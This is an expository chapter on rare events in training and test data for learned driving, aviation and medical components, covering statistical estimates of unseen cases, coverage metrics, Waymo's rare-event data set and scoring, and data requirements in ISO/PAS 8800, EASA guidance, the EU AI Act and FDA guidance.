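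Suppose that a share *p* of all images shows a particular kind of scene, such as a green school bus. If the team collects *n* images independently, the probability that none of them shows it is

(1 − p)^n

If something appears in one image in a million, a set of a million images has a 37 per cent chance of containing no example of it, and a set of three million has a 5 per cent chance. In general, if it appears in a fraction *p* of images, a set needs about 3/*p* images to have a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one example.

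The images must be sampled independently. A camera that records ten images a second produces three million in about 83 hours, but each image looks almost the same as the one before. If the scene changes completely every 20 seconds, recording three million different scenes takes nearly two years of continuous driving.

Roads also have many rare kinds of scene. Suppose there are 10,000 of them, each appearing in one image in a million, so that together they make up 1 per cent of all images. After a million images, about 3,700 kinds are still missing, so about 0.37 per cent of further images, or one in 270, will show a kind that the team has never recorded.

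### Estimating the unseen share from single sightings

A real team doesn't know how many rare kinds of event exist or how common each one is. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, needs only the collected data. The team divides the number of kinds that appear exactly once by the number of images. The result estimates the chance that the next image will show a kind the team hasn't collected yet.

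In the example, about 3,700 kinds appear exactly once in the first million images, which gives a correct estimate of 0.37 per cent. After three million images, about 1,500 kinds have appeared exactly once, so the estimate is 1,500 divided by three million, or 0.05 per cent. This is also correct, since about 500 kinds are still missing.

This works because any image in the set can be treated as the newest arrival. That image shows a new kind only if no other image shows the same kind, so the share of images whose kind appears exactly once in the set is a good estimate of the chance that the next image will show something new. The method extends to kinds that are rare but already in the set. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) gives the general form, which estimates the chance that the next observation belongs to a kind seen exactly *k* times.

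A data requirement could use the estimate directly: "The team shall collect images until the number of kinds seen exactly once is below 0.01 per cent of the number of images." With the 10,000 kinds, this would take about 4.6 million images.

A team that checks the estimate every evening and stops the first time it falls below the limit will tend to stop on a day when the estimate is too low by chance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound that stays valid however often the developer checks it. The bound applies to failures instead of images, and limits the chance that the next test reveals a failure unlike any earlier one. In its basic form, the method assumes that the tests are a random sample of actual use and that somebody can tell a new kind of failure from an old one. The researchers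 tried it on records of AI coding agents, not on driving.

All these estimates depend on what counts as a kind. If Brown's team sorted its pictures only by type of vehicle, a green bus would count as a bus, and the estimate would not include it among the unseen kinds.

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, measured how much this choice matters using 1,533 recordings from wearable motion sensors. Sorting the recordings by activity gave 14 kinds. Adding the tilt of the sensor gave 44, and adding the intensity of the movement as well gave 78. With a still finer division, they estimated that about 95 per cent of use would fall into kinds with fewer than five examples. They calculated this from the observed frequencies, which treat a kind with no examples as impossible, so a Good–Turing estimate would be at least as high.

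Almost any data set looks empty if the cases are divided finely enough, so the 95 per cent estimate is useful only after somebody has decided which differences matter to the component. Green paint may greatly affect how the component performs, even if a few degrees of tilt have no effect.

### Three thousand tests for one kind of bus

Showing that a component handles green school buses can take thousands of test images, although a single image is enough to include one in the data. Suppose a requirement allows an error rate of no more than 0.1 per cent on green school buses. A component with exactly that error rate would pass *n* independent tests without a mistake with probability 0.999^n, which falls to 5 per cent at about 3,000 tests. The team therefore needs about 3,000 test images with no mistakes to be 95 per cent confident that the component meets the requirement. If the component makes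 one mistake, the team needs about 4,700 images in total.

If green buses appear in one image in a million, a team would have to collect three billion random images to get 3,000 of them. The team therefore has to search for green buses, stage them or generate them. Filming the bus from Greenville for five minutes would produce 3,000 images, but they would not be independent.

A component that only just meets the requirement will usually fail this test. Even a component with an error rate of 0.05 per cent, half the allowed rate, has a 78 per cent chance of making at least one mistake in 3,000 images.

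The same arithmetic applies to whole vehicles. In a 2016 report, RAND, a US research organisation, gave the US road death rate as 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is lower. Waymo's cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver by February 2026.

Even then, the miles would have to come from the same software. Lorenzo Strigini, in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, accepted RAND's reasoning but pointed out that it assumes neither the system nor the way it is used changes. Koopman (2025) replied that every software update may invalidate the earlier experience. Waymo's experience supports his point: after its August 2025 software release, its cars began to move off too early after stopping for school buses.

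### Counting pairs of attributes

When a team knows which attributes matter, it can check for combinations of them directly instead of waiting for them to turn up by chance. But eight attributes with five values each, such as five colours and five kinds of weather, make 5^8, or 390,625, combinations, and no team could collect and label good examples of all of them.

Combinatorial coverage is a less demanding measure. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines it as the proportion of valid combinations of *t* values that appear in a data set. With *t* = 2, only pairs of values count. Eight attributes with five values each form 28 pairs of attributes, each with 25 pairs of values, for a total of 700. Every image contains 28 of these value pairs, so a few dozen well-chosen images could cover them all. With *t* = 3, the total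 rises to 7,000.

If the attributes include vehicle type and colour, "bus, green" is one of the 700 pairs, and a program would report it missing from Brown's pictures. If colour is not one of the attributes, the same pictures could reach 100 per cent coverage without a green bus.

In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, describes a subtler omission. Someone stands with a hand on a stop sign's pole. If the pole is fixed in the ground, a car should stop, let the person cross, and then drive on. If the person is a road worker holding the pole, the car has to stay until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Both scenes contain a person, a pole and a stop sign, so a list of objects would count them as the same combination unless it also recorded whether the pole is fixed.

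Data that covers every pair of conditions can also miss a fault that occurs only when three are present together. In Atlanta, a school bus was loading, the car approached from the side, and the driveway may have hidden the lights. A data set could contain each pair of these conditions but never all three.

Before engineers can count combinations, they have to divide continuous attributes, such as distance, into a finite number of steps, as *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification* (2023) notes. They also have to decide which combinations are valid. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) gives "sunny with snow and a rainbow" as a combination that a program might request, and proposes filtering such requests by how likely the scene is and how hard it is to obtain.

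Coverage is most useful for deciding what to collect next. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) compares a labelled data set with unlabelled examples to find combinations that occur only in the unlabelled ones. People can then label the examples that contain those combinations first. But a single picture is enough to count a pair as covered, so a requirement also needs to set a minimum number of pictures for each pair.

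### Why fixing failures one at a time may not be enough

If a team can't collect data on every kind of rare event in advance, it could put its cars on the road, wait for failures and fix each one. Koopman calls this "drive/fail/fix" in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018). He argues that it may never make the cars safe enough, because surprises may have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which each kind is very unlikely but there are so many kinds that their combined risk is large.

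His later essay compares this to estimating the value of a lottery ticket from a sample of a million tickets. The chance of winning the US Powerball grand prize is about one in 292 million, so the sample almost certainly contains no grand prize, and the estimate leaves out the largest payment. Severe crashes, which safety engineers most need to know about, are similarly rare per mile.

Adding two groups to the earlier example shows the effect. The first has 100,000 kinds that each appear in one image in 10 million, and the second has a million kinds that each appear in one image in 100 million. Each group makes up 1 per cent of all images.

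| Images collected | Unseen share, first 10,000 kinds only | Unseen share, all three groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.37% | 2.26% |
| 10 million | 0.00005% | 1.27% |
| 100 million | Practically zero | 0.37% |

Ten times as much data practically solves the problem with only the first group, but removes less than half of the unseen share with all three. Even a hundred times as much only reduces that share to the simpler example's starting level. Fixing failures individually is slower still, since fixing a thousand of the rarest kinds would change the result for one image in 100,000.

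*What's Hard About Long Tails?*, an online essay, makes the same argument and states its underlying assumption that the rare problems differ so much that "patching one won't fix the others". For learned components, this assumption is the weakest point of the argument, because they can sometimes apply what they learn from one case to another. SMIRK's detector found three human figures it had never been trained on. But VGG16 recognised recoloured tractors and failed on recoloured school buses, so nobody can assume that fixing one case will fix others.

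One reply to the same essay is that real tails end somewhere. It gives the example of an insurance company, whose largest possible payout is limited by what it insures. This is true of the size of a loss, but it is less reassuring about the number of kinds of rare event, because the tail in the table also ends and the team still needs 100 million images to get near the end.

*No, you don't need to drive a billion miles to test* argues that a company doesn't have to find every rare event before release. It describes testing on tracks, then on roads with safety drivers, and in simulation through every dangerous variation that engineers can think of. The company then lets customers use the cars, watches the accident rate and limits where the cars operate if the rate gets too high. This is a workable plan for learning about rare events, since a large fleet encounters more of them than any test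 programme, but it exposes passengers and pedestrians to those events. Koopman objects that aviation would never have become as safe as it is by waiting for crashes.

He thinks companies need to catch only enough rare cases for the remaining risk to be acceptable, which he considers easily a decade away. Until then, he expects robotaxis to depend on remote assistants. The car has to detect when it needs help, and the assistant has to understand the scene accurately, have enough time and control to resolve the situation, and rarely make mistakes. Detecting the need for help is especially difficult because learned components often assign high confidence to unfamiliar things, as the two-feature classifier did with the garden shed.

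Koopman defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, but he goes too far when he counts every mistake that isn't due to an equipment defect as an edge case. That would include the crash in Tempe, although its documented faults were in the design.

### Waymo's collection of rare events

Mobileye's *Why learning from data gets harder in the tail* gives another reason rare scenes are hard to learn. Most scenes allow several safe responses, but a recording shows only the one the driver chose. Common scenes recur so often that the recordings include the alternatives, whereas a rare scene may appear only a handful of times. Mobileye sells driving systems and has its own approach to promote, but Waymo designed a public data set partly to deal with the same problem.

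Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, describe this data set, which contains 4,021 recorded segments of difficult driving. It is meant for end-to-end driving, in which a single learned system receives camera images and outputs a planned path. Each segment lasts 20 seconds and has video from eight cameras. There are 2,037 segments for training, 479 for validation and 1,505 for testing. (The paper gives the total length as about 12 hours, but 4,021 segments of 20 seconds come to 22.)

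To find these segments, Waymo wrote criteria for types of rare event, such as:

| Category | Examples of what the search looked for |
|---|---|
| Construction | A changed route because of a closed road; a person in uniform directing traffic |
| Pedestrians | Someone crossing who is hidden or hard to see in the weather |
| Cyclists | A cyclist losing control nearby |
| Debris | Animals, glass, a flooded road, fire at the roadside |
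| Special vehicles | Emergency vehicles that block the road or require the car to pull over |
| Spotlight | Scenes with certain rare objects, which Google's Gemini model searched for |

Programs applied the criteria to the labels that Waymo's software attaches to its recordings, with help from a language model that can process images. In one set of recordings covering 6,391,012 miles, this search selected 6,888 miles, or 0.1 per cent. People then reviewed the selection and kept about 30 per cent of it, or 0.03 per cent of the original miles.

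That figure of about one mile in 3,000 is for all the rare events together. A fleet that drives two million miles a week, as Waymo's did in late 2025, would record over 600 such miles every week. The individual kinds of event are much rarer, but the paper doesn't give their frequencies.

The search could also find only what someone had listed and the software had labelled. If the software failed to detect a pedestrian, that scene would probably not match a criterion about pedestrians. The criteria do not name school buses, so although the spotlight search or another criterion may have selected some, a team could satisfy every published criterion without including any.

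### Scoring a plan against human judgement

For each scene, Waymo's raters choose the earliest moment at which the difficulty is visible. A program generates up to 64 possible paths for the next five seconds and narrows them to about a dozen, from which the raters choose three different ones. Each path starts with 10 points. It loses two points for each fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and one for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. At least one of the three paths has to be acceptable, with a score of 6 or more.

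The planner being tested gets the score of the rated path that it matches best. It gets the full score if its position after three and five seconds is within set distances of that path, and progressively less if it is farther away:

score = rating × 0.1^(d − 1), for d greater than 1

Here *d* is the planner's deviation divided by the allowed deviation, taking the larger of the sideways and forward values. At 11 metres a second or more, the allowed sideways deviation after five seconds is 1.8 metres. A plan that deviates by 2.16 metres from a 10-point path scores 6.3 at that moment, and one that deviates by 2.7 metres scores 3.2. The scores for the two moments are averaged, and any average below 4 is raised to 4.

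Because of this minimum, a planner gets 4 points for turning right when every rated path turns left. An average of 8.1 could come from a planner that gets 4 in one scene in five and about 9.1 in the rest. A safety requirement would need to limit the number of 4s, which can't be determined from the average.

The test also never carries out the plan, so the planner doesn't have to respond to the results of its choices, and other road users can't react to them. Xu and colleagues explain that realistic simulation would have required too much computing power. According to the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), such ratings depend on the raters' instructions and on how the scenario is presented, and do not replace tests in which the plan has consequences.

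### What raised the scores

The best result in Waymo's paper was 7.986, from a planner called Poutine. Seo and Joa (2026), in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, reached 8.135 in October 2026, the highest published score at the time. Scores on the spotlight scenes are clearly lower, as these results from *DriveMA* (2026) show:

| Planner | Overall score | Spotlight score |
|---|---|---|
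| DiffusionLTF | 7.717 | 6.414 |
| UniPlan | 7.780 | 6.654 |
| FROST-Drive | 7.856 | 7.094 |
| DriveMA-2B | 8.060 | 7.251 |

Waymo tested whether training on the rare segments helps. Adding them to a baseline planner's training data raised its score on similar scenes from 7.14 to 7.22. Giving the planner images from several cameras raised the score by the same amount again, to 7.30, and having it generate several plans for each scene raised it to 7.39.

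System design also contributed a lot to the recent gains. Seo and Joa took an existing driving model that writes out its reasoning before it plans a path, left it unchanged, and trained a small controller on 120 scenes to adjust how strongly the reasoning influences the path. In *GGDriver*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) had their planner examine the parts of the image that each possible path passes through. It scored 8.110, compared with 7.783 for their copy of the planner it was based on.

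The effect of data from other sources is less clear. Xu and colleagues conclude that such data helps planners based on language models. Yet HMVLM, which trained only on Waymo's rare segments, scored 7.736, while AutoVLA, which also used two other collections, scored 7.556. These planners differ in several other ways, so we can't tell from their scores what effect the extra data had.

None of these scores shows that a planner is safe in a particular kind of event. If the 1,505 test segments were divided evenly among Waymo's 11 categories, each category would have about 137. If a planner made no serious mistakes in one category's 137 segments, we could conclude only that its rate of serious mistakes in that category is probably below 2.2 per cent.

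### Generated scenes

When a team can generate scenes by computer, rarity no longer limits how many examples it can get. A team that needs 3,000 images of green school buses can generate them instead of searching three billion images, although it still needs some real ones if it follows Brown's rule against synthetic test images.

In February, Waymo (2026) presented the Waymo World Model, a learned simulator that produces camera images and matching lidar measurements. It is based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Because the videos cover far more than driving, the simulator can generate scenes that Waymo's cars have never recorded. Published examples include a tornado, an elephant on the road and a pedestrian dressed as a dinosaur.

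Engineers can describe the weather or a whole scene to the simulator in words, place other road users and traffic signals, or change how the car drives. For example, they can replay a recorded encounter with the car continuing instead of yielding, to find out whether that would have been safe. The simulator can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into what Waymo's own sensors would have recorded.

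Waymo claims that all this prepares its software for rare events, but doesn't report how much it helps. A convincing test would train the same software with and without the generated scenes and compare the two versions on real recordings of a rare event. On Waymo's data set, DiffusionLTF, which trained partly on scenes from the CARLA driving simulator, scored slightly lower than UniPlan, which did not. These scores can't replace such a test, because the two also differed in their other training data.

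When Alcorn and colleagues added rendered objects to a training set, the network improved greatly on those objects but much less on others of the same kinds. A learned simulator might avoid that problem because it can produce far more variety than their 30 computer models against a grey background. But it could cause new problems, because all its scenes share the simulator's errors about rain, movement or a bus's flashing lights. These shared errors also make 3,000 generated tests less independent than 3,000 photographs. Koopman expects generated training data to help with some combinations of familiar things but not to be sufficient.

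Developers who simulate an event still have to decide what the car should do in it. Waymo's February examples of simulated events included a flooded residential street, yet in April one of its cars drove into a flood it had detected.

### Who chooses what to simulate

Generating scenes in a simulator doesn't reveal the kinds that nobody has thought of, because an engineer has to think of a green school bus before typing "green school bus". None of Waymo's published examples shows a school bus, although its cars had been passing stopped school buses for months.

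A program can make part of the choice. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives rewards for good results. The program controls the car's surroundings, for example by adding sensor noise or moving other vehicles, and searches for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure. Engineers don't have to imagine the sequence in advance, but the program can change only what the simulator allows. If every school bus in the simulator is yellow, the program will never find a failure that depends on the bus being green.

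Tests can focus on dangerous conditions and still account for how likely those conditions are. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* uses the example of one vehicle following another. In random tests, nearly all the driving would be uneventful. Suppose the vehicle in front brakes dangerously hard in one trip in 100,000, and the team simulates only those trips. If 200 of 1,000 simulations end in a crash, the estimated crash rate is 20 per cent of one in 100,000, or one in 500,000 trips. Simulating 1,000 random trips would almost certainly have produced no crashes.

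This calculation needs the true frequency of hard braking, which again must be estimated from data in which hard braking is rare. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) reports that models of driver behaviour fitted to ordinary traffic drastically underestimate rare dangerous actions, so simulators that use them often fail to reproduce realistic collision rates. If hard braking occurs in one trip in 100,000 but the model puts it at one in a million, the estimated crash rate will be ten times too low, however many simulations the team runs.

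## What standards and laws ask of training data

Collecting thousands of examples of a rare event is expensive, and a developer who skips it may lose nothing until there is an accident. Standards and laws can change this by making adequate data a condition of selling the product. Four sets of rules are relevant to the cases discussed so far: an international specification for road vehicles, European guidance and a proposed rule for aviation, Article 10 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, and US guidance on medical devices. Each can be tested by asking whether a developer could comply using data that contain no green school bus.

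### ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, covers learned components in mass-produced road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which is more provisional than a full international standard. ISO published it in December 2024 and already lists it as due for revision. Carmakers follow it voluntarily.

*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025), by Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues at Qualcomm, which makes chips for cars, explains how to apply the specification's chapter on data. The specification lists properties that a data set should have, including accuracy, independence, representativeness and completeness. A complete data set covers "the defined input space, safety-critical scenarios, and plausible data perturbations". The paper's examples of incomplete data are a set with only a few images of nearby obstacles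 and one with no night images for a car that will drive at night.

Suppose a carmaker trains a car to stop for school buses using only pictures of yellow ones. If its definition of the input space lists types of vehicle but not their colours, it can argue that the data are complete. A reviewer could reply that an unusual paint colour is a plausible perturbation. The definition supports both readings, so whether the data are complete depends on how the carmaker described the input space.

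### The data set life cycle

ISO/PAS 8800 applies the V-model of conventional safety engineering to data. On the descending side of the V, the team derives data requirements from the component's safety requirements and its operational design domain. The team then designs the data set by deciding what to record, generate or alter, and which facts to store with each image, before collecting and labeling the data.

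On the way back up, the team verifies the data by comparing them with the written requirements, and validates them by checking whether they suit the intended use. It then maintains the data set as conditions change. Verification would not reveal the lack of green buses unless a requirement mentioned colour. Validation might reveal it if the team tested the component on vehicles it had not chosen itself.

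While writing requirements, designing and collecting, the team also looks for ways in which the data could be inadequate, and adds a requirement for each one it finds. This safety analysis takes up about six of the chapter's 15 pages, more than any other step. Abbaspour and colleagues recommend four established methods for it. Applied to Brown's classifier of military and civilian vehicles, they might produce results like these:

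| Method | Where the team starts | Possible finding |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard and operability study (HAZOP) | Guidewords such as "no", "less" and "wrong", applied to each property of the data | No green vehicles among the civilian pictures |
| Fault tree analysis | A known hazard, traced back to its causes | A civilian vehicle could look military because of its paint |
| Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) | Each part of the data set or collection process, and how it could fail | All the civilian pictures come from one car dealer's catalogue |
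| System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) | Unsafe decisions in the wider system, including those of people | The army moves the classifier to a region with different buses, and nobody updates the data |

Fault tree analysis seems the most likely to reveal the green bus problem without a hint. It starts from the hazard of classifying a civilian vehicle as military, and an engineer who asks what could cause that will soon think of green paint. HAZOP would reveal it only if somebody had already put colour on the list of properties. Abbaspour and colleagues warn that HAZOP is labour-intensive and relies on expert judgement, while a fault tree requires the team to identify the hazard first.

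Their sample requirements are much less probing than the analysis. One requires at least 2,200 frames in the real-world test set, and another requires at least 10,000 annotated images in the training and validation sets. They also list test cases for the second requirement, in which 11,000 annotated images pass, but 9,999 annotated images fail, as do 11,000 images of which only 9,500 are annotated. Anyone can check these requirements, but 10,000 annotated pictures of yellow buses would meet the second one. The test cases mostly test the program that counts the images, since an actual data set has only one size.

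They do give one example about what the images show. An engineer who knows from experience that cameras can mistake shadows for obstacles should test for that mistake, with generated or real pictures. This method, called error guessing, depends on somebody having seen the error or a similar one before.

Their treatment of independence is more useful. Test data are not independent if they contain neighbouring frames from the same videos as the training data, or if both sets come from the same streets in the same weather. They cite a study of nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two public collections of driving data whose training and test sets often cover the same places. When the researchers separated the sets by location, programs that draw road maps scored significantly lower. A carmaker could make its test data independent in this sense and still have no green school buses in either set.

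A carmaker following ISO/PAS 8800 must produce an assurance argument as evidence, much like an AMLAS safety case. Carmakers mostly judge that argument themselves or hire an assessor. In the United States, the regulator usually acts after cars are sold, through recalls.

### A camera that finds the runway

Aircraft makers need a regulator's approval before they can sell an aircraft. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects evidence that a learned system works safely "within its declared operational domain", including controls on how the developer collects, selects and labels data, and on the data's quality and representativeness. EASA's main guidance, a concept paper, distinguishes completeness from representativeness. Data are complete if they cover the whole operating domain, and representative if conditions occur in them about as often as they will in service.

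Landing by camera is one of the uses that Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, lists for learned components. Suppose a manufacturer wants a camera in a small aircraft to find the runway by day and in clear weather. It would begin by describing the operating domain with parameters, for example (the figures are invented):

| Parameter | Range | Number of divisions |
|---|---|---|
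| Distance to the runway | 300 metres to 5 kilometres | 5 |
| Angle to the left or right of the centre line | Up to 4 degrees | 4 |
| Angle of descent | 2 to 4 degrees | 2 |
| Light | Sun ahead, behind or to the side; overcast | 4 |
| Runway surface | Asphalt or concrete | 2 |
| Surroundings | Grass, sand, snow or buildings | 4 |

These make 1,280 combinations. Recording the conditions is easier than on the road, because a program can calculate the distance and angles from the aircraft's position and the surveyed position of the runway. Airport weather reports supply much of the rest. The manufacturer can then count the images for each combination.

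Counting images is misleading, though. An aircraft flying at 60 metres a second takes about 78 seconds to cover the distance in the table, and a camera taking ten images a second records about 780 images in that time. A set of 100,000 images could therefore come from only 128 approaches. Each approach covers all five distances but only one of the 32 combinations of light, surface and surroundings, so each combination would have an average of four approaches. All 128 approaches could also be to a handful of runways.

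A better requirement would be, "For each of the 32 combinations, the test set shall include at least 20 approaches to at least ten different runways, none of which appears in the training set." That comes to at least 640 approaches, or about half a million images.

The manufacturer also has to show that the data are representative, which can conflict with completeness. If 1 per cent of landings are in snow, a representative set of 5,000 approaches contains 50 with snow. Even if the camera detects the runway in all 50, the failure rate in snow could still be nearly 6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Adding 3,000 snowy approaches would give a much better estimate, but snow would then make up 38 per cent of the set. The manufacturer can resolve the conflict by calculating a separate failure rate for each condition and weighting each rate by how often the condition occurs in service.

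The green school bus problem also arises in this example. Airports mark a closed runway with large painted crosses, but none of the six parameters records whether the runway is open. A data set could therefore cover the declared domain completely without including a closed runway, and the camera might guide an aircraft towards one where people are working. No standard lists the colours people paint old buses, but runway markings do follow published standards, so an engineer who reads those standards line by line will find the cross.

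EASA's specialists would judge whether the parameters and the evidence are adequate, so they could reject a domain that omits closed runways, but only if they noticed the omission themselves. Werner (2026) observes in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* that EASA sets objectives for defining a learned component's operating domain, but that no regulatory guidelines exist on which tools and methods to use to meet them.

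### Rules that aviation is still writing

EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It consists of detailed specifications, acceptable means of compliance and guidance material, according to the Czech aviation authority's notice *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers data-driven systems and provides guidance on assurance, human factors and ethics. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had still not responded to them in September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. Until EASA completes both, manufacturers have the concept paper to work from. EASA is extending that too, and in June it released a draft third edition that adds systems with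 more autonomy and further techniques, such as reinforcement learning.

Industry is meanwhile writing a joint standard on how to develop learned components for aircraft and show that they are safe. EUROCAE, the European organisation for aviation equipment standards, calls it ED-324, and SAE International, its American partner, calls it ARP6983. They set up their joint committee in 2019. *ARP6983 / ED-324*, their slides from August 2025, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. In late October 2026, the committee's page on EUROCAE's website, *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December. Documents with supporting information and worked examples are due in June 2027.

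EUROCAE opened the draft to outside comments in *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025), so manufacturers can already prepare for the standard. But nobody can yet claim to comply with a final version. The worked examples, which would probably help most with a case like the runway, will be published last.

### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

Article 10 is already law, although its duties do not apply yet. It covers the training, validation and test data of high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes many safety components. These data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for the system's intended purpose. They must also reflect the place and setting where people will use the system.

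The European Commission's original proposal, in 2021, had none of these qualifiers. It required data sets to be relevant, representative, free of errors and complete, a standard that no large collection of photographs could meet. "Sufficiently" allows a data set to differ from the world in ways that don't matter for its purpose. A school bus detector would not need the right proportion of cloudy days in its data if the provider could show that clouds don't affect it.

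The phrase "to the best extent possible" softens the Act's requirements that data be free of errors and complete. The Act gives no figure for either, and it does not specify whether "possible" takes account of cost. A program can easily make pictures of green buses by repainting yellow ones, so a provider who knew about green buses and left them out could hardly claim to have done its best, though one who had never thought of them would have a better argument.

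That argument has limits, because Article 10 also requires providers to identify relevant gaps in their data, consider how to fill them, and examine the data for biases likely to affect people's health and safety. A provider who never checked how colour and label were related could therefore be in breach even without knowing about any particular bus.

The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep technical documentation, including where the data came from, how the provider selected them and how people labelled them. For most uses that the Act lists as high-risk, the provider assesses its own compliance, but national authorities can check afterwards and demand access to the data sets. An outside body generally has to assess products such as medical devices if the law for their sector already requires it.

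### Which vehicles Article 10 reaches

Article 10 would not apply to Brown's classifier, because the Act excludes systems made exclusively for military purposes. It also mostly does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which come under separate EU laws on vehicle approval and aviation safety. When the Commission adopts further rules on AI under those laws, the Act obliges it to take the requirements for high-risk systems into account.

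In aviation, EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as a response to the part of the Act that contains Article 10, and as support for using AI in the areas of aviation that Article 108 identifies. Waller's slides match EASA's ethics objectives to individual articles of the Act, including the duty in Article 10 to examine data for bias. Aircraft manufacturers would then be subject to this duty through EASA's specifications. For cars, the duty depends on future rules under vehicle law.

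The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the management of road traffic. A roadside camera that holds the lights at red while a school bus unloads could therefore fall under Article 10, though the camera in a car approaching the same junction would not. The Act as adopted in 2024 also covers chest X-ray software directly, through EU law on medical devices.

The Act's duties on providers were to apply from August 2026 for listed uses, such as traffic management, and from August 2027 for products, such as medical devices. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until these duties apply, a data set without the green bus does not breach Article 10, however "sufficiently" is interpreted.

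### FDA guidance on medical devices

For medical devices, the equivalent of the green bus is the collapsed lung without a chest drain. *Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development* (2021), from the US Food and Drug Administration and its Canadian and British counterparts, lists ten principles, including that data sets should be representative of the intended patient population and that training and test sets should be independent.

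In January 2025, the FDA expanded on these principles in a draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. It recommends that manufacturers explain how they collected their data and determined the correct labels, why the data represent the device's intended patients, and how well the device performs on relevant subgroups. FDA guidance is not legally binding, even in its final form. A manufacturer can take another approach, but it must still satisfy the FDA's reviewers before selling a device that needs their clearance.

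If a hospital is to use the X-ray detector on new X-rays, the "intended patient population" has no drains yet, so a test set of mostly treated patients does not represent it. On a plain reading, ChestX-ray14 would not meet the principle for this use, although it might be acceptable for software that checks on patients after treatment.

A reviewer can apply this reading only if somebody has recorded which images show drains, and manufacturers often don't report results even by sex or age. The FDA has the advantage that its reviewers can ask questions before a product is sold. If a radiologist among them asks about drains, the manufacturer has to find the untreated cases and report the results for them.

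### Whether such clauses are too vague to test

An engineer could reasonably object that none of these texts contains a data requirement that can be checked. "Sufficiently representative" is as uncheckable as "use the right data", and SMIRK's team removed the word "sufficient" from its requirements. Vague clauses also tend to favour the developer, who knows the data far better than an inspector does and can nearly always describe them as sufficient for something.

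ISO says in the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 that AI has too many applications and changes too quickly for "detailed requirements" on how to reach an acceptable level of risk. A 2015 list of the road users that training data must include would probably have left out rental electric scooters, and a regulator can take years to amend a list. Developers would also have good reason to collect only what the list required. SMIRK's data contained every type of pedestrian in its own specification, yet it included no girls. If a regulator had written that specification, the developer could have presented the gap as legal compliance.

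Each criticism is valid for the text it addresses. A law can avoid some of these problems by requiring developers to write their own checkable requirements and then meet them, and the texts for roads and aviation already tend toward this approach. But a developer can still write requirements that are easy to meet, such as 10,000 images of anything, so an independent reviewer has to be able to reject them. EASA and the FDA can do this before a product is in use. A carmaker that follows ISO/PAS 8800 may face no such reviewer, and under Article 10 many providers will assess themselves. Whether a developer faces independent review probably affects safety more than the choice between "sufficient" and "complete".

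Fixed lists do work where the law already specifies what a system must recognise. The signals on a school bus and the markings on a runway follow written standards, so a regulator could require a set number of test recordings of each and would need to update the list only when the standards change. The list would have to be a minimum, since it would not cover cases such as a school bus picking up children with its lights hidden behind a hedge.

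For everything else, a clause can be general and still be checkable. It could read, "For each dangerous confusion between two classes, the developer shall list the features that usually distinguish them, and shall test the component on at least 200 different objects for which each feature points to the wrong class." For military and civilian vehicles, green paint would be near the top of the list, so the developer would have to find at least 200 green civilian vehicles and 200 military vehicles in other colours. An inspector could count them, and could object if paint was not on the list. The clause would still apply when someone invents a new vehicle, but it would miss features that nobody knows the component relies on, such as the plain grey background in the experiment by Alcorn and colleagues.
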